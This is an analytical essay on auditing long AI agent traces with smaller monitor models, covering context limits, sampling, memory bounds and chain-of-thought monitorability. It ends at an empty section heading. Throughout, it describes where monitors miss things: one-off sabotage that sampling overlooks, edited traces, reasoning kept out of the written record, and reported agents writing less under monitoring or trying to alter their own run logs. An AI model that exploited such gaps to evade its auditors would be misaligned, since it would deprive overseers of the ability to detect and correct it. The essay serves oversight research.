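# Can a Model Audit the Reasoning of a Larger Model Whose Context Exceeds Its Own?

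## Why an auditor may be unable to read everything it audits

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands, opening files and searching the web, and uses the results of each step to choose the next. It leaves a text record that someone has to check, because agents make mistakes and sometimes do things nobody permitted. People alone can no longer keep up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) generates thousands of these records when it tests models, and the case study in AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covered 6,390 of them, many as long as dozens of printed pages. Language models now do much of the checking, but a record may be too long for the checking model to take in, and the model that wrote it may be more capable than the checker.

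A *trace* is the full written record of a model's work, consisting of the instructions it received, its written reasoning, its tool calls (commands sent to other software) and their results. The *auditor* is the model or person checking the trace, and the *audited model* is the model that produced it. Many papers call the auditor a monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as now common in that role, reading an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

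AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses "audit" only for checks made before a model's release. Here the word also covers checks made during the model's use or after an incident. The time available to the auditor varies considerably among these checks. An investigator can spend days on one trace, while an auditor that must approve each command before it runs may have seconds.

This problem belongs to *scalable oversight*, the study of how weaker overseers can supervise systems that exceed them in ability or output. Long traces are primarily a problem of output volume, because even a fully competent auditor cannot verify text it has not read.

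### Tokens and context windows

Language models read text in *tokens*, each a word or a fragment of one. The usual rule of thumb is three quarters of an English word per token, but the rate depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. *Claude Context Window*, a guide to the models of the AI company Anthropic, puts a million tokens at about 750,000 words for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 555,000 for Claude Opus 4.8, which has a newer tokenizer. If the auditor and the model that wrote a trace use different tokenizers, the trace can therefore take up a third more tokens for one than for the other.

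A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares this to a "working memory" and states that the model's own response counts towards the limit. So an auditor's instructions, the trace, and the auditor's reasoning and verdict must all fit in one window.

An audited model can produce a trace longer than its own context window. For long runs, Anthropic recommends compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of the conversation and the agent continues from there. An agent can also delegate parts of the job to sub-agents, each with its own window. If someone has kept the full trace of such a run, perhaps no model, including the audited one, ever had all of it in context at once.

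### Length, reading and ability

An auditor can fail on a long trace for quite different reasons, and the bare verdict "nothing found" looks the same in every case.

If an agent's trace is longer than the auditor's window, the auditor may never receive some of it, such as a command in the middle that copies a customer's records to an outside server. This is a *length shortfall*. It depends only on the lengths of the trace and the window, so the auditor's skill does not make up for it.

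Even if the whole trace fits in its window, the auditor may miss the command, because language models tend to overlook more in long texts than in short ones. This is a *reading shortfall*. An auditor's *reliable reading length* is the longest text on which its measured accuracy stays acceptable. It is a better guide to what the auditor can check than the advertised window, which is often much longer. What accuracy is acceptable depends on how much harm a miss would do.

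An auditor has an *ability shortfall* when it cannot recognize an error it has read, whatever the length of the text. Suppose that instead of copying records, the agent wrote a proof in which one step does not follow, or a program that passes its tests by exploiting a gap that expert programmers overlook. The auditor could read every token of the proof or program, with nothing else in its window, and still accept it.

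A simple experiment helps to distinguish a reading shortfall from a lack of ability. Someone who knows where the fault lies gives the auditor only that passage, plus any background a competent reader would need. If the auditor catches the fault there but misses it in a full trace that fits its window, it has a reading shortfall. If it misses the fault in the short passage too, it probably lacks the ability to recognize it.

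These shortfalls also need different remedies. A larger context window fixes a shortfall in length but may not help the auditor read what fits. Splitting the trace into short parts helps with both length and reading, but it separates material that makes sense only together. Neither remedy makes the auditor more capable.

An auditor's ability can also depend on how much computing time it has to reason. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that when a weak monitor checked a strong agent, giving the monitor more computing time improved the agent's monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far an observer can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. Monitorability rose more steeply with computing time when the monitor could also read the agent's written reasoning. An auditor that fails at first may therefore succeed with more time, but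 the result doesn't show that time alone can make up for every gap in ability.

### How long traces and windows are now

The traces of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, and the tasks behind them are getting longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is how long the work would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the horizon was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

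The 27-hour figure is somewhat uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The growth rate barely changed, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the 27 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 hours, which is still longer than a normal working day, to 62 hours.

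Longer tasks take more tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents used thousands of tokens on cybersecurity and software tasks that take a person a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour, and billions on tasks that take a week. No model completed one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

These figures are for tokens consumed, but a trace can be far shorter. An agent commonly rereads the conversation so far at each step. If each of 100 steps adds 5,000 tokens, the trace is 500,000 tokens long, but a model that rereads everything at every step consumes 5,000 + 10,000 + … + 500,000, or about 25 million tokens. Running several attempts at one task in parallel also increases consumption without lengthening any single attempt.

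Writing speed gives another rough check. The independent tester Artificial Analysis measured one leading model at 103 tokens a second in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At that speed, a single copy writing without pause would produce 4 million tokens in about 11 hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two models, which share one underlying model, took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (put it into a form a computer can check). Thirty hours of uninterrupted writing at the same speed would produce 11 million tokens. Real agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, which lowers the count, while tool results and the work of sub-agents raise it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* advertises the earlier Fable 5 as able to work for days at a time and delegate to sub-agents.

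Context windows have not kept pace. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens. Its closest rival, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, has 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input (TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*). Cheaper models are the natural candidates for auditing in bulk, and two of Anthropic's, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also have windows of a million tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Sonnet 5.5*; Anthropic, *Claude Haiku 5.5*). The last column below gives the list price of reading 4 million tokens once, excluding the auditor's output.

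| Model | Context window (tokens) | Input price per million tokens | One reading of 4 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8 | $32 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | $8, or $16 in requests above 272,000 tokens | $32 in short requests, $64 in long ones |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,000,000 | $2 | $8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | from $0.10 | from $0.40 |

So a cheap auditor can now have a context window at least as large as that of the model it checks. A trace of 500,000 tokens fits into any of the four, though it remains unclear how well the auditor would read it and whether it could follow the reasoning. A trace of 4 million tokens is too long for all four.

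### Why use a smaller auditor at all

The most obvious reason is cost. At the prices above, a developer who audits a thousand 4-million-token traces a day would pay $32,000 a day for Claude Fable 5.2 to read each trace once, or as little as $400 a day for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Speed matters most when the auditor has to stop an action before it happens. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, took 232 seconds to produce the first token of an answer. Waiting nearly four minutes for every command would make most agents very slow. Anthropic offers Haiku 5.5 for work where such delays matter, including classification.

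A developer may also choose a weaker auditor because it is easier to trust. If the developer worries that a very capable model might deceive its overseers, it has little reason to use a second copy to oversee the first, since the copy may have the same fault or cover for the original. An older or smaller model is less able to carry out a hidden plan, and its developer has usually had more time to learn its habits. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose a list of claims for outside evaluators to test inside an AI company. These include the claim that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control and the claim that the monitors can themselves be trusted. Using a stronger auditor makes the first claim easier to show but the second harder.

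In practice, many developers accept the second difficulty. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another, and monika_j and Hobbhahn note that companies often build monitors from their own internal models. An auditor as strong as the audited model should have a smaller shortfall in ability, but it still cannot fit 4 million tokens into a window of one million. A smaller model can also be more skilled than a larger one at a specific task. With special training, an explainer model built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters has outdone the much larger GPT-4 at describing what individual neurons in a network respond to. Such training probably has to be repeated for each kind of checking.

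### A running example

In a hypothetical audit, the trace is 4 million tokens long, or about 3 million words, which would take a person 200 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The auditor is a language model with a context window of 200,000 tokens, but it can read only 50,000 tokens reliably. The developer cuts the trace into 160 *pieces* of 25,000 tokens, each short enough for the auditor to read in one pass.

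If the trace is split into pieces of 25,000 tokens, the auditor's context window can hold eight of them, a twentieth of the trace, with no room left for instructions. The auditor can reliably read only two pieces' worth of text at once, which is enough for one piece, its instructions and some notes on what came before. Any piece, however short, may still contain a step the auditor can't follow.

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular model. The 200,000-token window matches the simulated coding session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, but the models in the table offer five times as much. The proportions would be the same with a million-token window and a 20-million-token trace. The reliable reading length is also an assumption, and for a real auditor it has to be measured.

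To judge the whole trace, this auditor first has to identify the claim at issue, because "the agent never ran a forbidden command" and "the final proof is correct" require different reading. It then has to find out whether the trace contains the evidence, since a model can reach a decision without writing down its reasons. Only then does it help to measure how much text the auditor reads reliably, split the trace accordingly, and combine 160 findings into one verdict. If reading in pieces cannot settle the claim, the auditor can ask the audited model for a *certificate*, an object delivered with the answer that lets the auditor verify the answer without repeating the search that found it. Or a second model can point to where it thinks the error lies. Experiments with judges who lacked the text, the ability or both give some idea of how much such help can achieve. Before anyone relies on the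 verdict, the auditor needs to be tested on traces whose faults the testers already know.

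## Which claims can be checked from parts of a trace

If one argument is right, the auditor in the running example should not attempt the audit. The argument is that an auditor must represent a stretch of reasoning to judge it, which means keeping track of what the agent concluded and from what. An auditor whose window holds a twentieth of the trace can't represent the whole trace, so it can't audit the whole trace. Splitting the trace would not help, because one auditor would still have to hold all the parts at once to see whether they make sense together.

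Much of the argument's authority comes from two results in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

### Two theorems about regulators

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes a game between a disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table, R sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. R's goal is to keep the number of different outcomes as low as possible. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, R has to change column every time D changes row to hold the outcome steady. Once R has used every column, the next row must produce a new outcome. With r rows and c columns, at least r/c different outcomes therefore occur. Ashby's example had nine rows and three columns, so R could not get below three outcomes.

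If "variety" means the logarithm of the number of possibilities, this becomes the law of requisite variety:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator's moves)

Ashby applied the law to a small regulator of a very large system. If the regulator's capacity is fixed, redesigning its internal structure cannot raise the maximum control it can achieve.

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby moved from counting responses to asking what a regulator must contain. They called a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how widely they are spread. An optimal regulator may have several responses to the same state of the system, but all must lead to the same outcome, because if two led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by favouring one. It can therefore drop all but one response to each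 state without raising the entropy. This leaves a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses, and Conant and Ashby counted any regulator with such a mapping as a model of the system.

Both results now appear in work on AI oversight. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) turn the law into a test for companies that deploy agents. The variety that human overseers can handle, multiplied by the gain from their tools, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. They conclude that people without such tools are bound to fail. *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?* (2025) treats an evaluator as a regulator that must correctly output "pass" or "fail". It predicts that evaluators will need increasingly elaborate models of the task and, eventually, of the AI system itself.

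### What the theorems leave open

The 1970 theorem proves less than its title states. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and said only that these are unnecessarily complex. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and that its definition of "model" would include a regulator that merely copies its input to its output. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that with a definition this loose, the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models. On Thobani's account, a real model makes predictions that represent the system and that the agent can use.

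*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. Its "model" consists of beliefs that an outside observer can attribute to the regulator. Because those beliefs may be trivial, the theorem is too weak to show that a small auditor must fail.

The law of requisite variety is better supported, since its proof is short and correct. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, dismisses it as "a limited tautology". Ashby might have agreed that it is a tautology, because he insisted that the law does not depend on experiment. It concerns which arrangements of a table are possible, so whether it rules out an audit depends on what the audit's table looks like. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) invokes the law against relying on a single point-in-time audit to oversee a fleet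 of agents, but describes this as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

### A verdict needs less than a model

In an auditor's table, the rows are all the traces it might receive, the columns are "accept" and "reject", and the outcomes are "right" and "wrong". "Right" appears in the "accept" column once for every acceptable trace. Ashby's proof requires that no outcome repeat within a column, so it does not apply to this table, where almost every entry is a repeat.

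Ashby also gave a version of the law for this case. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the lower bound on the variety of outcomes drops by log k. Suppose there are N possible traces and half of them are acceptable. Then k is N/2, the auditor has two moves, and the bound is log N − log(N/2) − log 2 = 0. So the law is compatible with an auditor that outputs only one bit and is always right. It does not determine how much the auditor must read and remember to compute that bit.

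The premise that an auditor must represent the reasoning is therefore too strong. The auditor has to tell acceptable traces from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't need to distinguish one acceptable trace from another. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) adopt this standard for language models that judge other models' answers. In their account, a judge is adequate if the information it receives lets it separate cases that deserve different verdicts.

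The experiments varied what the judge saw. In one case, an assistant said that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When given the passages, the same judge found a price range in the first passage and flagged the error. One benchmark measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, with chance at 0.5. The best of three judges without the source scored 0.587, while the worst judge with the source scored 0.775.

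A better judge could not make up for missing evidence, but the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to preserve 98% of the judge's recall, the share of real errors it found. Most of the quantitative predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from Ashby's theory failed, so the case rests on these measurements. They are encouraging for auditors of long traces, but someone has to find the relevant 11%, which may take most of the effort in a trace of 4 million tokens.

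Ashby similarly argued that a small regulator may cope if disturbances are less varied than they first appear because some combinations never occur. He called such a restriction a constraint. If an agent can affect the outside world only through tool calls, and these make up 5% of a 4-million-token trace, an auditor looking for forbidden commands needs to read only 200,000 tokens. A developer can also reduce the variety in advance. *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes a term for such passive protection, called buffering. For example, an agent without network access can't send customer records to an outside server, so nobody has to search its trace for that.

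### Four kinds of claim

How much the auditor needs depends on what it is asked to establish.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the auditor carries between pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The agent never ran a command on the forbidden list | Whether it has found a violation yet |
| Counting | The agent made at most 500 paid requests | A running total |
| Comparing | The agent never sent out a file after learning it was confidential | The names of the confidential files |
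| Whole-trace | The agent did not slant its research towards a conclusion chosen in advance | Possibly everything |

An auditor can refute a local claim with one bad piece, but it needs all 160 pieces to confirm the claim, because the violation could be in any of them. It can read the pieces in any order or give one to each of 160 copies of itself. A small change of wording can make a claim no longer local. To check "The agent ran no command that the user had not authorised", which resembles the example in the table, the auditor may have to match a command with an authorisation a hundred pieces away.

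Counting takes very little memory, since a total of up to 4 million fits in 22 bits. The auditor can also estimate a count from a sample. If 20 randomly chosen pieces contain 50 paid requests, the whole trace probably contains about 400. The estimate is poor if the agent made most of its requests in one burst.

Counting *different* things is much harder. To count how many different customers' records the agent opened, the auditor has to remember which customers it has already seen. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) includes the exact number of distinct items among the quantities that require memory proportional to the size of the problem.

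A comparing claim can fail even when each piece of the trace looks fine on its own. For example, the user tells the agent in piece 12 that a spreadsheet is confidential, and in piece 140 the agent attaches that spreadsheet to an email. Attaching a file is ordinary for an agent, so an auditor can detect the breach only if it has both facts in view.

With a whole-trace claim, the meaning of each part depends on the rest. An agent that wants its research to reach a certain conclusion might drop an outlier at one step and choose a convenient statistical test at another, with a defensible reason each time. The bias shows only in the pattern across dozens of such choices. An auditor could count how many choices pushed the result each way, but may be unable to tell which way a choice pushed it without knowing what came later.

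A commenter on *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?* recommends measuring only simple things and validating them extensively, and accepts that evaluators will often have to weaken their claims. An auditor can likewise replace "the research was unbiased" with something like "the agent gave a reason for every data point it dropped". The new claim is local if the agent always states its reason where it drops the data point. Because the new claim is weaker, the auditor's report should not present it as the original one.

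### What an unaided auditor has to remember

An auditor that reads a trace piece by piece takes notes as it goes. Notes of s bits can be in at most 2^s states. If there are more possible traces than that, at least two of them must leave the auditor with the same notes, and it will treat them alike from then on.

Collisions are bound to happen in the running example. If a token can take about 65,000 values, it carries up to 16 bits, so the trace can hold up to 64 million bits, while an auditor that fills its entire window with notes can hold only up to 3.2 million. But a collision does no harm when both traces should get the same verdict. One bit of notes is enough to check the claim about forbidden commands, even though almost all traces then collide.

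Proving that an auditor must fail requires a claim whose correct answer differs between colliding traces. The standard example is the INDEX problem. In Cormode and colleagues' version, a reader sees a stream of u bits once, in order, and only afterwards learns a position q. The reader must then report the bit at that position.

If the notes are shorter than u bits, there are more possible streams than states of the notes, so two different streams leave identical notes. Asked about a position where the streams differ, the auditor gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. An auditor that is never wrong therefore needs at least u bits of memory.

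Allowing some mistakes reduces the required memory only by a constant factor. Suppose the bits are random and independent, and the auditor must be right 90% of the time at every position. A guess that is 90% reliable leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, so the notes must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about each position. These amounts add up, so the memory must still grow in proportion to the stream.

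Claims that compare two parts of a trace are subject to this limit too. *Annotations for Sparse Data Streams* (Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues, 2014) analyses streams using two players, Alice and Bob, who each hold part of the input. In the audit, Alice would have the list of confidential files from the first half of the trace, and Bob the list of files sent out in the second half. They must determine whether the lists share a file, and Alice may send Bob only one message, which corresponds to the auditor's notes. If Bob's list contains just one file, he needs to know whether it is on Alice's list, which is the INDEX problem. The general problem includes this case, so it is at least as hard.

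Suppose the agent in the running example had access to 100,000 customer records, and an investigator asks after the audit whether it opened record 61,204. The auditor needs 100,000 bits, one for each record, to be sure of answering any such question. An ordinary program can easily store those 12.5 kilobytes, but a language model that takes notes in words uses far more space. If the agent opened half the records and each entry in the notes takes five tokens, the notes take 250,000 tokens and don't fit in the window. If it opened only 50 records, the notes take 250 tokens. Chakrabarti and colleagues study such sparse streams because many real data sets contain only a small fraction of the items that could occur.

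Whether the auditor learns the question before or after reading matters at least as much. Cormode and colleagues note that INDEX and the related problems would be easy if the reader knew the question before it saw the data. An auditor told to watch for record 61,204 needs only one bit of memory for the answer. Developers can therefore make the audit much easier by writing down the claims before the auditor starts to read. If someone has kept the trace, the auditor can also go back once it knows the question and search for the record's number, or at worst reread everything. The memory limit is most serious for an auditor that watches a run live and can't go back. Even then, help from a prover can reduce the memory it needs to roughly the logarithm of the stream's length.

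The argument from representation is correct for an auditor that must be ready for any question about a trace. Wentworth repaired the 1970 theorem by giving the regulator information in two rounds. The regulator keeps as little as it can from the first round, and the second determines which of many decision problems it faces. If those problems are varied enough, an optimal regulator has to retain everything the first round revealed about the state of the system, in the form of a probability for each possible state. INDEX has the same structure, since the question comes last. An auditor in this position needs something like a model of the whole trace, but one with a fixed list of claims does not.

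### Reading a sample of pieces

Memory is one cost and reading is another. Suppose the auditor can afford to read only 20 of the 160 pieces and picks them at random. If exactly one piece is bad, the chance that it is in the sample is 20/160, or 12.5%. If 16 pieces are bad, the chance of missing all of them is

(144/160) × (143/159) × … × (125/141) ≈ 0.105

so the auditor finds at least one about 89% of the time. Reading 27 pieces would raise this above 95%. To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad piece, the auditor would need to read 152 of the 160, which saves hardly anything.

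The length of the trace barely matters when faults are widespread. If a tenth of the pieces are bad, a random sample of 20 finds at least one about 88% of the time, even in a trace a thousand times longer. All these figures assume the auditor recognizes a bad piece whenever it reads one. If it recognizes only four in five, its chance of finding the single bad piece falls from 12.5% to 10%.

Checking a sample of the trace is therefore more likely to catch carelessness than sabotage. A careless agent is likely to make errors throughout the trace, but an agent that wants to leak a file needs to do so only once, and the sample may miss that step. A missed error does less harm if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the outside answers it relies on change.

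A dishonest agent may also try to influence what the auditor sees. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) addresses this problem in a related setting, where an auditor checks random chunks of a model's internal computation to confirm that the operator ran the model it promised. Its analysis requires that the operator commit to the full record before anyone draws the sample and be unable to predict or bias the draw. The operator can still refuse to answer after seeing an unfavourable sample, so someone has to decide in advance how to treat a refusal. The same precautions make sense for a written trace, because the percentages above don't hold if the agent can edit its trace after learning which 20 pieces the auditor will read.

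### Comparing every pair of pieces

Random samples are even less useful for comparing claims, because the auditor needs both pieces of evidence. The chance that 20 random pieces include both piece 12 and piece 140 is (20 × 19)/(160 × 159), or about 1.5%.

The thorough alternative is to read every pair of pieces together. There are 160 × 159/2 = 12,720 pairs of 50,000 tokens each, for a total of 636 million tokens, compared with 4 million for one pass over the trace. At the list prices given earlier, the input alone would cost about $64 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $5,088 with Claude Fable 5.2.

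Even this is slightly too optimistic, because two pieces of 25,000 tokens use up the auditor's whole reliable reading length and leave no room for instructions. Cutting the trace into 200 pieces of 20,000 tokens makes room but raises the total to 796 million tokens. Comparing all pairs of n pieces means reading the whole trace n − 1 times, so an auditor with a shorter reliable reading length has to read more tokens in total. Finding a contradiction that shows only when three 25,000-token pieces are read together would take 669,920 readings of 75,000 tokens each, which is more than this auditor can reliably read at once.

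The auditor can often avoid all this because the items to match are known in advance. For the confidential spreadsheet, it can read each piece once and list which files the user declared confidential and which the agent sent out. An ordinary program then compares the lists. This works as long as the agent refers to the file by a name the program can recognize, but it would miss a spreadsheet whose contents the agent pasted into an email. It also fails when the auditor has to find two arguments, far apart in the trace, that rest on incompatible unstated assumptions.

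## Whether the trace contains the reasoning

Every method described so far assumes that the evidence is somewhere in the trace. Even with a window of 10 million tokens and a perfect reading of the trace, the auditor in the running example couldn't find out why the agent dropped an outlier if the agent never wrote down a reason. The reason may be missing because the agent worked without writing, because it left something out of what it wrote, or because a summary replaced the original text.

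In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless developers acted. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities, and examined sources of evidence including models' written reasoning and the design of their memories. By December, AISI had tested more models before their release. Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties oversight relies on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

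### Work done without writing

Researchers call a model's written reasoning its *chain of thought*. There used to be a good argument, set out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), that difficult reasoning had to appear there. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. It can only return a result from the top layers to the bottom for more processing by writing a token and reading it back. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can perform must therefore go through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

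The argument doesn't determine how hard a task must be before a model has to write out its reasoning, and that threshold has risen. AISI gave models maths problems, allowed them no written working, and rated each problem by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

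An auditor can still check the answer to such a problem, but it has no steps to read. On longer jobs, some of the work should remain visible. A task that takes a person 20 hours contains thirty 40-minute stretches, and an agent that did each one without writing out its reasoning would still have to pass its results to the next through text or files. The comparison is loose, since most agent work is not competition maths, but it suggests that long traces will still contain intermediate results, even where the reasoning between them is not written out.

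OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined the effects of pretraining (initial training on large amounts of text), architecture, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated text. It measured what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write.

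Better pretraining, as measured by lower perplexity, let models do more without written reasoning. Perplexity is the usual measure of pretraining and reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes in architecture also let models do more without written reasoning.

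Developers can't easily avoid this, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. draganover (2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*) collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading AI companies to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. draganover also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers several times. By Korbak and colleagues' reasoning, each loop adds steps the model can take before it has to write anything.

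Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report regularly how much reasoning their architectures allow outside the text, and wants outsiders to verify the reports. It proposes using Google DeepMind's measure, opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of computations a model can perform without passing through readable text. An auditor could use this figure to judge how much reasoning the model may have done between two lines of a trace.

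### Control over what the model writes

A model may also write at length but leave out the part that matters. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling their written reasoning. The researchers combined questions from existing benchmarks with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or use only lowercase letters. They ran more than 13,000 such tasks on 13 models, whose reasoning complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

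In more recent tests, AISI asked models to omit specified content from their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The March study also found that models had less control in longer reasoning. Length is otherwise the auditor's main problem, but here it helps the auditor a little. However, an agent that is hiding something needs this control only where the subject would come up, which may be a small part of the trace.

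The causes are less clear than for silent work. In the November study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase control. Yet in March, one small open model's score had fallen more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on maths. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards. A model can also have this ability without anyone knowing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model that was current in October, but that the test for this control didn't exist when Google released the model.

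Wang and colleagues call both of their measures "imperfect proxies" for monitorability, because they measure what a model can do, while an auditor needs to know what it usually does. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning in ordinary use, and one that can omit a topic on request may never do so unasked. AISI has given no figures on how common such omissions are in real use. OpenAI explained in March that researchers would ideally study models that had developed bad goals on their own and see whether they could keep those goals out of their reasoning. Testing whether a model can obey an instruction about lowercase letters is a practical substitute, but it could overestimate or underestimate the danger.

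The models' behaviour, like the proxies, suggests that their reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. In one AISI test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported a marked drop in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and Google DeepMind conceded a decline for Gemini 4 Argon. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

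### Summaries written by the audited model

Even reasoning that a model did write down can be missing from the record. If a developer saves only the agent's latest context, anything that the compaction summaries left out is lost. In some set-ups the agent itself decides what to keep. For example, the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% this way, so a model's own notes can be good enough for difficult work. They can still be inadequate for an audit. To continue a job, an agent has to know which plan it is following but can usually forget why it rejected the others, whereas an auditor needs those reasons.

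In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such memories lose. They collected records of agents browsing the web, writing software, querying databases and playing games, among other tasks. For each record, annotators wrote 12 questions whose answers were clearly in it, for a total of 2,496 questions. Some asked what happened at which point, and others asked which conditions had to hold before an action was possible or how a hidden state had changed.

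Many systems that compressed the record or retrieved parts of it did worse than a model with the full record in its context. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to two flaws in these systems. They compress agent records as if they were conversation, which contains plenty of padding, while almost any identifier in a machine-generated log may matter later. They also retrieve passages that resemble the question, but the passage that explains an event may not resemble the question. A system that stored causal links between events and could search by keyword reached 57%, about 11 points more than the best existing memory system. That is still a poor basis for an audit, although the benchmark tested memory systems built for agents, not auditors.

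Losses also accumulate with repeated summaries. Suppose the agent in the running example summarises its context to 20,000 tokens whenever the context reaches 400,000. It does this ten times over a trace of 4 million tokens. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail from the beginning, the detail has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of surviving all ten.

Auditing the ten summaries instead of the trace would reduce the reading to 200,000 tokens, a twentieth of the trace, but the audited model wrote the summaries and chose what to include. This matters even if the model is honest. If it dropped 14 data points and wrote only that it "cleaned the data", an auditor who reads the summary has no reason to look further. Summaries that the auditor writes also lose detail, but the audited model doesn't choose what goes into them.

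### Keeping the original beside the summary

The simplest remedy is to keep the raw log as well as every summary. This takes little storage, since 4 million tokens of text come to about 16 megabytes at four characters a token. The software that runs the agent should write the log to a place the agent can't change, because 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own run records. Their reasoning remained readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in tampering with it.

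An auditor that has both the original text and the agent's summaries can check each summary against the text it replaced. A piece of 25,000 tokens and a summary of 20,000 fit within the auditor's reliable reading length of 50,000, with 5,000 tokens left for instructions. Checking every piece that the agent summarised requires reading about 7 million tokens, less than twice the length of the trace.

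The summaries are also worth keeping because they show what was in the agent's context later. If the agent emailed out the confidential spreadsheet after its summaries had omitted the user's warning, it may simply have forgotten the warning. If the warning was still in its context when it attached the file, forgetting is a much weaker excuse. An auditor with only the final context, or only the raw log without the summaries, might not be able to tell these cases apart.

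None of this recovers reasons the agent never wrote down. To capture those reasons, developers would have to change what models write.

### Training models to write more informative reasoning

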